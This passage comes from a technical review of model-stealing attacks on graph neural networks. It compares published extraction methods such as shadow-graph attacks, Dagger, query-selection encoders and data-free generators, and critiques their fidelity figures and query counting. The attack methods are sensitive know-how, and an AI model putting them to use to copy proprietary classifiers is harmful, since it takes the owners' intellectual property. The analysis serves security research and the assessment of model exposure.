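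*Efficient Model-Stealing Attacks Against Inductive Graph Neural Networks* (2024) improves on the original attack by adding contrastive learning, which trains a model to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same node and its surroundings. On six datasets, the new attack had higher fidelity and accuracy than the original with fewer queries.

### How much of the gain comes from querying

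Shen and colleagues credit the queries for the difference between their fidelity on Pubmed and the 81.8% of Attack-3. Accuracy alone could account for that difference, as the calculation for independent errors showed. The two experiments also differ in nearly everything else:

| | Attack-3 | Shen and colleagues, soft labels |
|---|---|---|
| Target | GCN with 16 hidden units, transductive | GIN, GAT or GraphSAGE with 256 hidden units, inductive |
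| Target accuracy | 80.6% | 90.5–92.4% |
| Attacker's graph | 1,300 nodes as stated, possibly about 9,900 | About 5,900 nodes |
| Attacker's labels | True labels for some nodes | True labels for all nodes, plus the target's answers |
| Division of the network | By community | At random |
| Surrogate accuracy | 79.9% | 86.9–87.5% |
| Fidelity | 81.8% | 89.8–92.4% |

The querying attacker may have had fewer nodes, but it had a true label for each of them (see the row on labels). This weakens the claim that it managed with less data.

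Shared mistakes again give a better test than fidelity. By the same bounds as for Attack-3, the surrogates on Pubmed with soft labels repeated these shares of their targets' mistakes:

| Target | Least | Most |
|---|---|---|
| GCN (Attack-3, no queries) | 10% | 55% |
| GIN | 37% | 68% |
| GAT | 31% | 65% |
| GraphSAGE | 58% | 79% |

The GraphSAGE surrogate of the GraphSAGE target repeated more of the target's mistakes than Attack-3's surrogate could have. For the other two targets, the ranges overlap with Attack-3's, so we can't tell from the published figures whether querying helped. The GraphSAGE pair is the fairest one to compare with Attack-3, whose target and surrogate also shared an architecture. The comparison is still imperfect, because a target that is wrong on only 9% of nodes probably makes most of its mistakes on the hardest ones, where another model is likely to make the same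 mistakes.

The queries may not have helped an attacker who wants accuracy. The target learned from 20% of the nodes, and the attacker had true labels for another 30%, drawn at random from the same network. Training directly on those labels should have produced a classifier about as good as the target or slightly better, but the surrogates in the main results were less accurate than their targets in 53 of 54 cases. Forcing the encoder to imitate the target first may have discarded information that the labels could have supplied. Training the same surrogate on the same graph with and without the target's answers would show whether the queries helped. It would also provide a baseline for fidelity, which the comparison with Attack-3 can't.

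Queries should improve accuracy mainly when true labels are scarce. The experiments give the attacker every label, so they don't cover the case where the attacker would most need the target's answers.

### Twelve attacks under one protocol

Differences in data, targets and budgets also make most other comparisons in this literature unreliable. *GraphIP-Bench*, the 2026 benchmark by Zhao and colleagues, aims to remove these differences. It runs twelve attacks on ten networks, with separate sets of nodes for training, validation, testing and querying. The default target is a GCN with 16 hidden units. Each attack gets the same five query budgets, from 0.05 to 1.00 times the size of the test set. For Cora's usual test set of 1,000 papers, that would be 50 to 1,000 queries.

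The benchmark includes versions of six of the seven attacks in Wu and colleagues' classification. One of them, MEA3, corresponds by name to Attack-3. On Computers, a network of products that Amazon customers bought together, MEA3's fidelity rose from 53.8% at the smallest budget to 64.8% at the next and 79.5% at the largest. On Cora, its accuracy rose from 67.1% at the smallest budget to 79.6% at a quarter of the test set and 81.1% at the largest. Attacks in this family generally gained little from budgets above about half the test set.

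MEA3 probably does not use a separate shadow graph. If it did, these numbers would be the most direct recent evidence on shadow graphs. Zhao and colleagues have put their attacks into the PyGIP library, whose version of Attack-3 queries the target and merges two subgraphs. In the PyGIP documentation, the target trains on the original graph and both subgraphs appear to come from the same dataset, so the "shadow" nodes would lie inside the target graph. The benchmark may use a different version of the attack, but its results fit this description.

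The results also suggest that MEA3 trains on the target's labels. If it trained only on true labels, there would be no obvious reason for a query limit to affect it, unless the limit also controlled the number of labelled nodes. At the largest budget on Cora, its fidelity was 92.7% and its accuracy was 81.1%, so it must have shared the target's mistakes on at least 11.6% of the nodes. The benchmark's undefended GCN is 79.4% accurate on Cora, which means those nodes account for at least 56% of the target's mistakes. The surrogate in Attack-3 can have repeated at most 45% of its target's mistakes.

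Zhao and colleagues compare this 92.7% with Attack-3's published 79.0% to check their implementation, and they attribute gaps of up to 14 points to differences in protocol. For MEA3, a likelier reason is that it queries the target, unlike the original Attack-3. The gap alone doesn't prove this, because their version of Attack-2 also beat its published fidelity by 14 points, even though both versions of that attack use queries.

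MEA3's fidelity averaged 83.3% across the seven networks in the benchmark's original set and all five budgets. The counterpart of Attack-0, whose attacker has no shadow graph, averaged 83.8%. This protocol almost removes the distinction between the two kinds of attacker. MEA3 kept its fidelity when the attacker lost either the real features or the real links, but its fidelity fell to 21.6% when the attacker lost both.

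The term "black-box" doesn't separate these cases. Shen and colleagues use it for an attacker who can't see inside the model. PyGIP also uses it for any attack that lacks at least one of node features, links or a shadow graph. Under PyGIP's usage, an attacker with a complete shadow graph could therefore count as black-box just because they have no links from the target graph.

The Computers results need particular caution because the target may have been poor. When Zhao and colleagues tested an interface that returns only the predicted class, which does not change the prediction, their GCN was right on 34.8% of Computers nodes, compared with 90.0% for a GCN that Song and colleagues trained on the same dataset. If the extraction experiments used a similarly weak target, much of MEA3's fidelity on Computers would be agreement on wrong answers. Models that overuse the largest class can agree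 often without either having learned much. In one of Song and colleagues' control experiments, the surrogate's scores match those of a model that puts every Computers node in a single class, yet its fidelity was 43.3%.

Three networks that Zhao and colleagues added to the original seven make the task harder in other ways. Most datasets in this field have high homophily, meaning that links usually join nodes with the same label, as 81% do on Cora. On RomanEmpire, a network of words from a Wikipedia article, only 29% do, and the best attacks using real data reached a fidelity of 77% with a budget of a quarter of the test set. On a citation network with 40 classes, the best attacks reached about 75% to 82%. But low homophily does not always protect a target. On AmazonRatings, where 45% of links join nodes with the same label, the best attacks still exceeded 93%. Its classes are ratings from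 one to five, so linked products with different labels may still have similar ratings.

### When the target sees links the attacker does not have

Even under a common budget, an attacker may receive more than it could obtain in practice. Song and colleagues examined public code for earlier attacks and found that, apart from a few attacks on inductive models, it runs the target on the full graph and then returns the outputs for the attacker's nodes. They name Wu and colleagues' code as an example. The papers describe attackers with limited access, but the target in the code uses every neighbour of those nodes, including neighbours the attacker is not supposed to know about.

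Training on the target's full-graph answers inflates results in two ways. First, the labels are more accurate, since a graph network usually predicts better with more of a node's neighbourhood. Second, fidelity is normally measured against the target's predictions on the full graph, so the attacker trains on the same kind of labels that the test uses. An attacker who submits only a fragment of the graph may get a different answer for the same node, and a surrogate that reproduces that answer will be marked wrong.

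The difference can be large for a GCN. If a paper has three neighbours with three links each, its own words and those of each neighbour get a weight of one quarter. If the attacker submits the paper alone, its own words get a weight of one, and the target classifies it as though it had no citations. An attacker who holds a random 5% of the nodes will often have a paper but none of its neighbours. For a paper with four neighbours, about the average on Cora, the chance of this is 0.95⁴, or 81%.

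Song and colleagues found that the target's labels generally became less accurate as it received fewer links, although on Cora and Pubmed a small fragment was sometimes worse than no links at all. Labels also differed more between architectures. On isolated nodes from the Computers dataset, one pair of targets gave the same label only 51% of the time. The labels were also unevenly distributed across classes. On Cora, a GAT target assigned its most common class 45 times as often as its least common one.

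Their own attack, *Dagger*, works with such fragments. The attacker may query 5% of the nodes, can send only the links between those nodes, and receives hard labels. It has no true labels. *Dagger* first converts each node's features into a hidden representation, H₀, without using links, so that an isolated node still has a useful one. It then spreads information along whatever links exist:

Hₖ = (1 − α) · Â · Hₖ₋₁ + α · H₀

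At each step, the node keeps a fraction α of its original representation, between 10% and 30% in the experiments. The surrogate trains on the target's labels and on artificial examples made by blending the representations of two nodes from different classes. For a blend of 70% one node and 30% another, it learns to predict the same mixture of their labels. Finally, the attacker freezes everything except the last layer and retrains that layer with equal numbers of examples from each class, correcting for how often each class appeared in the target's answers. Blending helps most when the attacker has few answers. Without it, fidelity to a GAT target on Cora dropped from 76.3% to 57.4%.

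The table gives *Dagger*'s results as ranges over four target architectures. Boundary fidelity covers only the nodes where the target's two highest probabilities differ by less than 0.2.

| Dataset | Queries | Target accuracy | Surrogate accuracy | Fidelity | Boundary fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 135 | 80.4–87.5% | 67.4–76.5% | 73.7–76.3% | 32.9–41.9% |
| Pubmed | 985 | 84.3–86.0% | 83.3–84.0% | 91.7–93.7% | 54.5–62.5% |
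| Computers | 687 | 88.6–90.1% | 71.5–84.3% | 72.8–88.6% | 31.3–60.3% |
| Coauthor Physics | 1,724 | 95.0–97.0% | 95.2–95.5% | 95.0–97.6% | 51.9–59.3% |

On Cora, these surrogates agreed with their targets less often than Attack-3's surrogates did without any queries. The experiments used different targets and test nodes, so they don't rank the two attacks, but they do show that a labelled shadow graph can help an attacker more than a few poor answers to queries. For the GCN target on Cora, fidelity was 13 points higher than it would be if the surrogate and target made errors independently, about the same margin as in Attack-3.

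On Pubmed, however, *Dagger* used one sixth as many queries as Shen and colleagues, only hard labels and no true labels, yet matched or exceeded the fidelity they obtained with soft labels. Its surrogates must have repeated at least half of their targets' mistakes, perhaps partly because they learned only from the target's labels. *Dagger*'s attacker also queried nodes on which the target had trained, an advantage that the holder of a separate community lacks.

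An attacker doing reconnaissance looks for small changes that alter the target's decision, so nodes near the boundary between two classes matter most. On Cora, the surrogates matched the target on only 33% to 42% of these nodes. An attacker who knew the target's two leading classes for each node would do better by choosing between them at random.

Missing neighbours are a less serious problem for an attacker with a real shadow graph. A rival that holds a whole community can send most of its nodes with their neighbourhoods intact, without any access to the target graph, provided the service accepts outside nodes. Only nodes with links out of the community would lose neighbours. The random samples in Shen and colleagues' experiments had far fewer links than a whole community would, so their attacker was worse off in this respect than the rival they had in mind.

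## What does a shadow graph add to a few target nodes or a small query budget?

A rival that holds one community of a social network might also control a few accounts in the target's community, or be able to send the target a hundred queries before the cost or the risk of detection grows too high. The shadow graph is then a supplement, and how much it improves the attack depends mostly on how many of the target's answers the attacker can get. Unlabelled data from the same domain has added more than 20 points of accuracy when the attacker had 10 answers, but attackers with tens of thousands of answers have done nearly as well with graphs they made up.

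### Combining a shadow graph with attack nodes

Wu and colleagues designed three attacks for someone who has a shadow graph and also knows part of the target graph. In Attack-4, the attacker controls some attack nodes and can see the links around them. It asks the target to classify these nodes and uses the answers as labels. It can't see the neighbours' features, so it estimates them from nearby attack nodes:

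x′ = α · mean(x/d, one link away) + (1 − α) · mean(x/d, two links away)

Here x is an attack node's features, d is its number of neighbours, and α sets how much the nearer nodes count. The attacker then trains one GCN on both this piece of the target graph and the shadow graph, with no links between them. Multiplying by Â therefore never mixes features from the two parts. They affect each other only through the shared weights, which have to fit the target model's outputs in one part and the shadow labels in the other.

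Attack-5 is for an attacker who knows the attack nodes' features but not their links. It generates the links with LDS, a method that searches for a set of links that helps a GCN classify the nodes correctly. The rest is the same as in Attack-4.

Attack-6 needs a different design because the attacker knows all the target graph's links but none of its features. As in Attack-2, it uses each node's index as its features, so the model has one feature column per node and can't share weights with a model trained on words. The attacker therefore trains separate models and combines their outputs:

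1. On the shadow graph, it trains one model on links and node indices and another on the real features and links.
2. It feeds both models' class probabilities for the shadow nodes (14 numbers per node on Cora) into a small neural network, which learns to predict the shadow labels from them.
3. On the target graph, it trains a new model on links and node indices, using the target's answers as labels. This model replaces its counterpart from the shadow graph in the final combination.

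The combined model has a practical flaw because its feature-based half can classify a target node only with that node's features, which this attacker is supposed to lack. The experimenters had those features, so they could still test the model.

The table gives fidelity, with accuracy in brackets. Attack-3, which uses the shadow graph alone, is the baseline.

| Dataset | Target accuracy | Attack-3 | Attack-4 | Attack-5 | Attack-6 |
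|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 81.6% | 79.0% (80.9%) | 79.0% (80.1%) | 80.7% (83.2%) | 79.1% (80.0%) |
| Citeseer | 69.7% | 71.4% (69.2%) | 73.6% (70.8%) | 72.7% (69.9%) | 73.1% (64.9%) |
| Pubmed | 80.6% | 81.8% (79.9%) | 83.7% (80.0%) | 81.8% (79.9%) | 81.3% (73.7%) |

Attack-4 was more accurate than Attack-3 on Citeseer and Pubmed, and its fidelity was about two points higher. On Cora, fidelity did not change and accuracy fell slightly, although Wu and colleagues write that Attack-4 improves both. Attack-5 had higher fidelity than Attack-4 on Cora, and its surrogate was more accurate than the target, although they write that Attack-5 has lower fidelity because its attacker knows less.

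Attack-6 was less accurate than Attack-3 on every dataset, by six points on Pubmed, where its results also varied widely between runs. Wu and colleagues explain that the combination relies mainly on its stronger, feature-based half. But if it relied on that half alone, accuracy should have stayed near Attack-3's level. The small network may give too much weight to the index-based half, because it learns from the same shadow labels that both halves have already fitted.

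### Why more attack nodes barely help

More attack nodes improve accuracy considerably in Attack-0, which has no shadow graph. On Citeseer, accuracy rose from 59.9% to 67.0% as the attacker's share of the nodes grew from 5% to 25%. With a shadow graph, extra attack nodes made little difference in Attack-4 and Attack-5 and none in Attack-6. Wu and colleagues explain the Attack-4 result by noting that the shadow nodes usually outnumber the attack nodes and their neighbours.

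Node counts can't be the whole explanation, because only labelled nodes contribute to the loss. The attacker in these tests had about 10% of the target graph's nodes, which would be 141 on Cora. If the shadow graph had the 140 labelled training nodes listed in the general settings, the attack nodes supplied about half of all the labels.

A likelier reason is that most of these labels repeat information already in the shadow graph. The Cora target classifies 81.6% of nodes correctly, so it predicts the true class for about 115 of the 141 attack nodes. Only the other 26 or so labels carry information about the target's mistakes. They are scattered among the correct labels, and a GCN that averages over neighbours will tend to treat them as noise.

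Attack-0 had much higher fidelity than Attack-4 (89.6% on Cora), and its surrogates repeated more of their target's mistakes. By the bounds used earlier, Attack-4's surrogates repeated at most 47% of their target's mistakes on Cora, 55% on Citeseer and 60% on Pubmed, which is below Attack-0's minimum on every dataset. True labels from the shadow graph could well pull a surrogate away from the target's mistakes, but we can't tell from this comparison whether adding the graph does harm, because the attacks also differed in other ways. Attack-0 faced a target trained on the whole network, and its attacker had about 25% of the nodes. On Cora that was 677 nodes, nearly five times as many answers as Attack-4 had.

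An attacker with a few accounts would want to know how much a shadow graph adds to them. A fair test would run Attack-0 and Attack-4 against the same target with the same attack nodes, but Wu and colleagues instead measured how much attack nodes add to a shadow graph.

Zhao and colleagues come closer to a matched test, since all the attacks in their benchmark face the same targets with the same budgets. Averaged over seven networks and five budgets, fidelity was 83.8% for their version of Attack-0 and 78.5% for their version of Attack-4, so adding the second graph seems to have hurt. It seems to have helped the attacker without links a lot, with average fidelity of 60.3% for Attack-1 and 83.9% for Attack-5. Much of that gap comes from runs in which Attack-1 failed outright, such as on Photo at the smallest budget, where its fidelity was 1.9%. On Cora, Attack-5 led by 82.1% to 70.6% with 100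 queries but only by 92.5% to 91.3% with 1,000.

The "shadow" nodes in this benchmark probably lie inside the target graph, as they seem to for its version of Attack-3, so these figures are weak evidence about data from a separate community. They are consistent with the idea that extra graph data helps most when the attacker has few answers from the target model.

### Unlabelled data and a hundred queries

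The attacks so far assume that the shadow graph comes with some true labels. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (Podhajski, Dubiński and colleagues, 2025) drops that assumption. The attacker has an unlabelled graph from the same distribution as the target's and may ask for hard labels on only a small, fixed number of nodes.

The surrogate consists of an encoder, which turns a node and its neighbourhood into a list of numbers, and a small classifier, which turns that list into a class. The attacker obtains the encoder without querying the target, then uses all its queries for the classifier.

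For inductive targets, the encoder is a five-layer GCN with random weights that the attacker never trains. It can still produce useful outputs because each layer multiplies by Â, which blends a node's features with its neighbours', and the random weights transform every node's features in the same way, so similar nodes get similar outputs. Podhajski and colleagues cite earlier work in which a classifier on top of a random encoder was 93.3% accurate on a network of Reddit posts, compared with 94.0% for a trained encoder.

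On Cora, the same comparison gave 69.3% and 82.3%. For transductive targets, the attacker therefore trains the encoder by self-supervised learning, using a task whose answers are already in the data. The method, LaGraph, trains the encoder to keep enough information to rebuild each node's features and to give a node nearly the same output when its features are hidden.

The attacker then uses k-means to group the encoder's outputs into as many clusters as it has queries, and submits the node closest to the centre of each cluster. The target's responses are the only labels the classifier learns from.

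The next table shows fidelity to a GraphSAGE target after 100 queries. "End to end" means the attacker trained the encoder and classifier together on the target's answers.

| Dataset | End to end, random queries | Random encoder, random queries | Random encoder, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | 47.0% | 77.0% | 82.7% |
| Coauthor CS | 74.5% | 74.5% | 79.2% |
| Coauthor Physics | 91.1% | 87.8% | 92.7% |
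| Photo | 83.3% | 87.8% | 89.8% |
| WikiCS | 71.0% | 71.4% | 73.6% |

The random encoder helped a great deal on Reddit and somewhat on Photo, did harm on Physics, and made little difference on the other datasets. The gains come from having fewer weights to fit, not from the attacker's data, because a random encoder is not trained on that data. The end-to-end surrogate has more than a million weights and only 100 labels, so a smaller one might have closed some of the gap on Reddit.

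Selecting which nodes to query does use the attacker's data, and it added two to six points on every dataset. This is a modest gain for an attacker who holds a whole graph, although the graph also provides the nodes to query.

Podhajski and colleagues' own results suggest that their attack reduces the number of queries needed by much less than they claim. They report 91% accuracy on Physics with 100 queries and estimate that the previous best method needs about 5,000 to do similarly well. But when they ran Shen and colleagues' attack with 100 random queries and the same surrogate architecture, it was 90.6% accurate. That attack did receive embeddings from the target, which are far more informative than hard labels. It also had higher fidelity on WikiCS (81.0% to 73.6%), although Podhajski and colleagues claim that their method consistently beats earlier ones on both accuracy and fidelity.

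### Ten queries

The encoder matters more in the transductive tests, where the attacker had only 10 queries. The figures below are the accuracy of GIN surrogates.

| Target | Dataset | Target accuracy | End to end, random queries | Self-supervised encoder, random queries | Self-supervised encoder, selected queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | Cora | 83.3% | 39.1% | 52.7% | 57.7% |
| GCN | Citeseer | 72.1% | 37.8% | 63.3% | 65.6% |
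| GCN | Pubmed | 80.0% | 57.1% | 69.1% | 69.9% |
| GAT | Cora | 80.6% | 42.9% | 46.9% | 51.8% |
| GAT | Citeseer | 70.3% | 39.8% | 44.8% | 60.3% |
| GAT | Pubmed | 77.7% | 53.3% | 61.9% | 64.0% |

Self-supervised training added between 4 and 26 points, and selection added between 1 and 16. Each figure averages only three runs, and some of them varied by 10 points or more, so the individual gains are rough estimates. Fidelity followed a similar pattern with a GCN surrogate and a GAT target. On Cora, it was 39.0% with end-to-end training, 56.3% with the self-supervised encoder, and 69.6% with both that encoder and selected queries.

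Choosing which nodes to query helps partly because a classifier can't predict a class missing from its training data. Even if Cora's seven classes were equally common, 10 random queries would miss one or two of them on average. K-means spreads the queries out, and in a test on Coauthor CS it covered more classes than random choice when the budget was small.

However, spreading queries too aggressively lowers fidelity, because with so few queries, typical nodes help the attacker more than unusual ones. On Physics, random choice gave a fidelity of 87.8%, compared with 77.2% for repeatedly choosing the node farthest from those already chosen and 54.1% for choosing the nodes with the most uncertain predictions.

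These transductive results probably overstate what a separate shadow graph would contribute. Podhajski and colleagues use the standard versions of Cora, Citeseer and Pubmed, and the attacker appears to train its encoder on the same graph that the target uses. If so, the encoder has already processed the features and links of the test nodes. An attacker with data from only a neighbouring community would have to train the encoder on that community and hope that it also works on the target's graph. The inductive tests use a random encoder, so they don't show whether it would.

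### Replacing the shadow graph with generated graphs

A shadow graph would add nothing if an attacker could do as well with made-up data. *Unveiling the Secrets without Data* (Zhuang, Shi and colleagues, 2024) describes STEALGNN, an attack that generates its own query graphs. It requires the attacker to know how many features the target takes as input, and the service to accept whole graphs from outside.

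A neural network called the generator turns random noise into a table of features for 250 nodes. The attacker then adds links, for example between nodes whose features are similar, and submits the graph to the target. The target returns a hard label for each node. The attacker trains the surrogate to reproduce those labels, and trains the generator to produce graphs on which the surrogate gets them wrong. Training alternates between the two, so the queries keep shifting toward graphs on which the surrogate still copies the target poorly.

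Training the generator requires knowing how a small change to the graph would alter the disagreement, and the attacker can't look inside the target to find out. Zhuang and colleagues try three solutions:

- **Type I** estimates the effect by submitting slightly altered graphs and comparing the results, which costs extra queries.
- **Type II** uses the surrogate as a stand-in for the target when calculating the effect.
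- **Type III** trains two surrogates and has the generator look for graphs on which they disagree with each other. The final copy averages their predictions.

The table shows fidelity to an inductive GCN target. The middle column gives the range over all three types and three ways of making links.

| Dataset | Real training data | Generated graphs | Random graphs, generator untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
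| Cora | 92.8% | 92.8–94.0% | 81.8% |
| Pubmed | 97.9% | 86.6–96.0% | 76.5% |
| Computers | 87.3% | 80.7–83.6% | 63.9% |
| OGBN-Arxiv | 85.9% | 80.8–83.3% | 68.6% |

Surrogates trained with generated graphs matched those trained with real data on Cora and fell a few points short on the two larger, harder networks. The accuracy gap was wider on Computers, where surrogates reached about 70% with generated graphs and 79.5% with real data.

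One of the three ways of making links is to make none, which leaves every query node isolated. This worked about as well as the other two, with a fidelity of 93.6% on Cora for Type I. Since a GCN doesn't learn Â, an attacker can learn much of what the weights do from isolated nodes, then put the real links back when using the copy. The links in a shadow graph therefore seem less useful than its features, at least against a GCN and with plenty of queries.

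### How many answers is one query?

Zhuang and colleagues set the budget at 100 queries, but each query is a graph of 250 nodes. As Podhajski and colleagues point out, that comes to 25,000 query nodes, or about ten for every node in the version of Cora used here. The total may be higher, because each round includes five training steps for the surrogate and the published algorithm generates a graph at every step. If those graphs differ, the target has to label at least 125,000 nodes.

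When Podhajski and colleagues limited STEALGNN to 100 nodes, less than half the number in one of its usual graphs, its fidelity fell to between 19.5% and 54.9% on their five inductive datasets. End-to-end surrogates trained on the target's outputs for 100 real nodes scored 27 to 58 percentage points higher. This is the best available estimate of how much real data from the same domain helps when the query budget is small, but the test is harsh on STEALGNN because its generator had almost no chance to learn.

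*GraphIP-Bench* seems to contradict this result. Zhao and colleagues include three data-free attacks modelled on STEALGNN, and two of them had the highest average fidelity of the twelve attacks across the seven original networks, at 87.7% and 89.8%. The best attack in the Wu family averaged 83.9%. On Photo, the stronger of these two data-free attacks reached 92.9% at the smallest budget. That budget is 5% of the test set, so it can't exceed 383 queries on a network of 7,650 nodes. Podhajski and colleagues got 24.9% from STEALGNN on the same dataset with 100 query nodes.

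The targets differ, but a budget at most four times as large seems too small to explain a gap of 68 points. It is more likely that the two papers count queries differently. Setting the budget as a share of the test set makes sense for real nodes, but it doesn't specify how to count a generated graph with hundreds of nodes. If each such graph counted as one query, the smallest budget on Cora would yield 12,500 labels instead of 50. The benchmark's ranking therefore can't show that generated nodes are as good as the same number of real nodes.

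Data-free attacks are not reliably strong in the benchmark. The version that trains only on hard labels had the highest fidelity of any attack on Cora at the largest budget, 96.8%, but on Photo its fidelity fell from 30.1% to 13.8% as the budget grew.

The benchmark's "data-free" results for other attacks also need careful reading. Its version of Attack-2 had a fidelity of 94.8% on Cora at the largest budget, with the setting on or off. A surrogate with only node indices as features and no links could not apply what it learned about one node to another. The unchanged score therefore suggests that this attack kept the real links in the "data-free" setting.

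## Why does it matter which part of the network the shadow graph comes from?

The part of the network that the shadow graph comes from matters when the attacker has few or no answers from the target model, because it then depends on real data. With tens of thousands of answers, it can make up its own graphs instead. If the attacker trains a surrogate on the shadow graph's true labels, the surrogate learns how features and links indicate classes in that part of the network, but the same features and links may indicate different classes in the target graph. If the target model classifies the shadow nodes, the attacker can learn how that model assigns classes, though the shadow graph may still have too few nodes of the kinds the attacker needs to learn about.

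### Four kinds of gap

Suppose the firm's classifier was trained on data from British users and the rival has data on American users. The distribution gap between these communities has four parts, and each needs its own measure.

There would be a gap in features if Americans wrote longer profiles than British users with the same interests. *Matcha* (Bao, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) and *Structural Re-weighting Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023) both define this gap within each class. Otherwise, a community with more music fans would seem to have different features just because music words are more common there. *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) estimates how far two groups differ by training a classifier to tell them apart. If e is the average of its error rates on the two groups, the divergence is 2(1 − 2e),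 which ranges from 0 for a classifier that does no better than chance to 2 for a perfect one.

Class proportions are easier to compare. If there are only two classes, and music fans make up 50% of one community and 80% of the other, half the sum of the absolute differences is 30%. These proportions matter most for nodes that are hard to classify, where a good classifier leans towards the more common class.

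Structure covers the number of neighbours per node (degree), the share of possible links that exist (density), and how often linked nodes belong to the same class (homophily). Averages can hide differences in all three. For example, two networks might both have an average homophily of 0.5, even if every user in the first has an even mix of friends and the second is split equally between users with only same-class friends and users with no same-class friends. In *Homophily Enhanced Graph Domain Adaptation*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2025) therefore compute the share of same-class neighbours for each node and compare the whole distributions. In one pair of citation networks, they found similar averages but larger differences among nodes with very low or very high homophily.

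Finally, the same evidence can point to different classes in different graphs. "Football" usually means soccer in a British profile but American football in an American one. Links can change meaning too. Liu and colleagues construct two graphs in which some nodes have no useful features, so only their links can reveal their class. With 100,000 nodes and suitable link probabilities, class A nodes in the first graph have about 2,000 neighbours and class B nodes about 1,500. In the second graph, class A nodes have about 2,500 and class B nodes about 2,000, so a node with 2,000 neighbours is an A in the first graph and a B in the second. A cutoff of 1,750 neighbours classifies such nodes almost perfectly in the first graph, but in the second it labels them all A and gets half of them wrong. A researcher can detect this kind of difference by training one model on labelled nodes from both graphs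 and checking whether it does worse than a separate model for each.

Liu and colleagues also compare links using a more detailed measure than homophily. For every pair of classes, they divide the number of links between the two classes by the number of possible pairs of nodes, then average the relative differences between the two graphs. The score is 0.56 for a version of Cora that they split by the variety of words in each paper, and 7.43 for two citation networks from different databases.

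This score is hard to interpret when the graphs differ in size. If one graph has twice as many nodes as the other but every node has the same number and mix of neighbours, each link probability in the larger graph is half as large and the score is 0.75. That is higher than the score for the Cora split, even though the neighbourhoods would be no different as input to a graph network. *Pairwise Alignment Improves Graph Domain Adaptation* (2024) avoids the problem by comparing, for each class, how many neighbours its nodes have and which classes those neighbours belong to.

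An attacker who has only the shadow graph can't compute any of these measures, because they require data from the target graph. They are useful to researchers and to an owner who wants to know how exposed a model is.

### Random samples and whole communities

When researchers divide a public dataset to make a shadow graph, the method they choose largely determines which gaps appear.

A random sample of nodes keeps the class proportions, features and homophily about the same. Homophily changes little because a link's chance of surviving doesn't depend on the labels at its ends. But sampling removes many links. In a 30% sample, each remaining node keeps an average of 30% of its neighbours, so a node that had four is left with 1.2 and has a 24% chance (0.7⁴) of losing them all. In a 5% sample, that chance is 81%, as mentioned earlier.

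Sampling damages a network less when its nodes have more links. Song and colleagues report an average of about 36 neighbours per node for the Computers dataset. A node with that many neighbours has only a 16% chance of becoming isolated in a 5% sample.

Sampling also changes how neighbours are distributed across nodes, as *Statistical properties of sampled networks* shows for networks where a few nodes have very many links. *Sampling properties of random graphs* calls random subnetworks "radically different" from regional ones. The rival in the running example has a regional subnetwork.

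Dividing a network by community has nearly the opposite effect. The best figures come from research on federated learning, in which several owners train a model together without pooling their data. *Personalized Subgraph Federated Learning* (2022) used the program METIS to divide networks into ten parts. On Citeseer, an average part had 212 nodes and 675 links, while a random part of about the same size had 72 links. The ten METIS parts together kept 92% of the network's links, and the random parts kept about 10%. The table gives the share of links kept for five networks, calculated from the published counts, and the median difference in class proportions between parts, measured as a Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the proportions are identical.

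| Network | Links kept by ten METIS parts | Difference in class proportions |
|---|---|---|
| Cora | 88% | 0.606 |
| Citeseer | 92% | 0.541 |
| Pubmed | 87% | 0.392 |
| Computers | 74% | 0.612 |
| Photo | 81% | 0.681 |

Smaller parts tended to differ more. With twenty parts instead of ten, the figure for Cora rose to 0.665. The researchers also divided each network in two and drew five random samples from each half. The median difference among these ten samples was only 0.297 on Cora, even though most pairs came from opposite halves. An attacker who holds half a network may therefore face a much smaller class gap than one who holds a tenth. Wu and colleagues divided Cora roughly in half, which could be one reason their surrogate lost so little accuracy.

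An attacker can also collect a shadow graph by searching for particular features, such as by crawling every profile that mentions a certain hobby. *Decoupled Subgraph Federated Learning* (2024) includes a similar division that groups nodes by their features and ignores links. This division cuts more links than a division by community, and each part tends to have too many nodes of one class.

Papers on extraction often ignore these differences and describe the attacker's graph as coming from the "same distribution" as the target's. Shen and colleagues use the phrase for two graphs drawn at random from one dataset, and say the graphs need not have the same characteristics. Podhajski and colleagues require only that both graphs be samples of the same dataset. By that definition, two communities in Cora that share hardly any subjects could count as having the same distribution.

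The definition also makes the attacker's position look more like the rival's than it is. When a network is divided at random, many shadow nodes are direct neighbours of target nodes in the full network. Two separate communities have few such connections, so results from random divisions probably overstate how well the rival would do.

### How a change in homophily misleads a surrogate

A small example shows how a structural gap can cause errors even when the features and class proportions match exactly. Half the nodes have the label +1 and half have −1. Each node has one feature, x, equal to its label plus random noise with variance 1. Each node has four neighbours, each of which independently shares the node's label with probability h, the homophily.

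Let m be the average of the neighbours' features. For a node labelled +1, m has mean 2h − 1 and variance (1 + 4h(1 − h))/4. The 1 comes from feature noise, the 4h(1 − h) from uncertainty about the neighbours' labels, and the division by four from averaging over four neighbours.

A linear classifier computes x + w·m and predicts +1 if the result is positive. The best weight for each piece of evidence is proportional to its mean divided by its variance. For x that ratio is 1, so the best weight for the neighbour average is

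w = 4(2h − 1) / (1 + 4h(1 − h))

This is 2.35 when h is 0.9 and 0.41 when h is 0.6. The classifier should rely mostly on a user's friends when friends nearly always share a class, and mostly on the user's own profile when they often don't.

Suppose the shadow graph has a homophily of 0.9 and the target graph 0.6. The table shows how accurate several rules are on each graph. The figures are calculated as if m were normally distributed, which changes them by less than half a point.

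| Rule | Weight on neighbours | Accuracy at h = 0.9 | Accuracy at h = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own feature only | 0 | 84% | 84% |
| Best rule for h = 0.6 | 0.41 | 90% | 85% |
| Best rule for h = 0.9 | 2.35 | 96% | 78% |
| One-layer GCN | 4 | 95% | 73% |

A surrogate that learned the best rule for the shadow graph would be 96% accurate there and 78% accurate on the target graph. The attacker would see only the 96%. Eleven points of the drop are unavoidable, because links carry less information in the target graph and even the best rule there is 85% accurate. The other seven points come from giving links the wrong weight for the target graph. A surrogate that ignored links altogether would be more accurate there than this one.

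The opposite mismatch does less harm. A rule from a graph with a homophily of 0.6 scores 90% on one with a homophily of 0.9. This is below the best possible score but better than ignoring the links.

If the target uses the best rule for its own graph, it agrees with this surrogate on about 83% of the target graph's nodes. All the disagreement comes from the weight, because both models use the same two inputs and neither has training noise.

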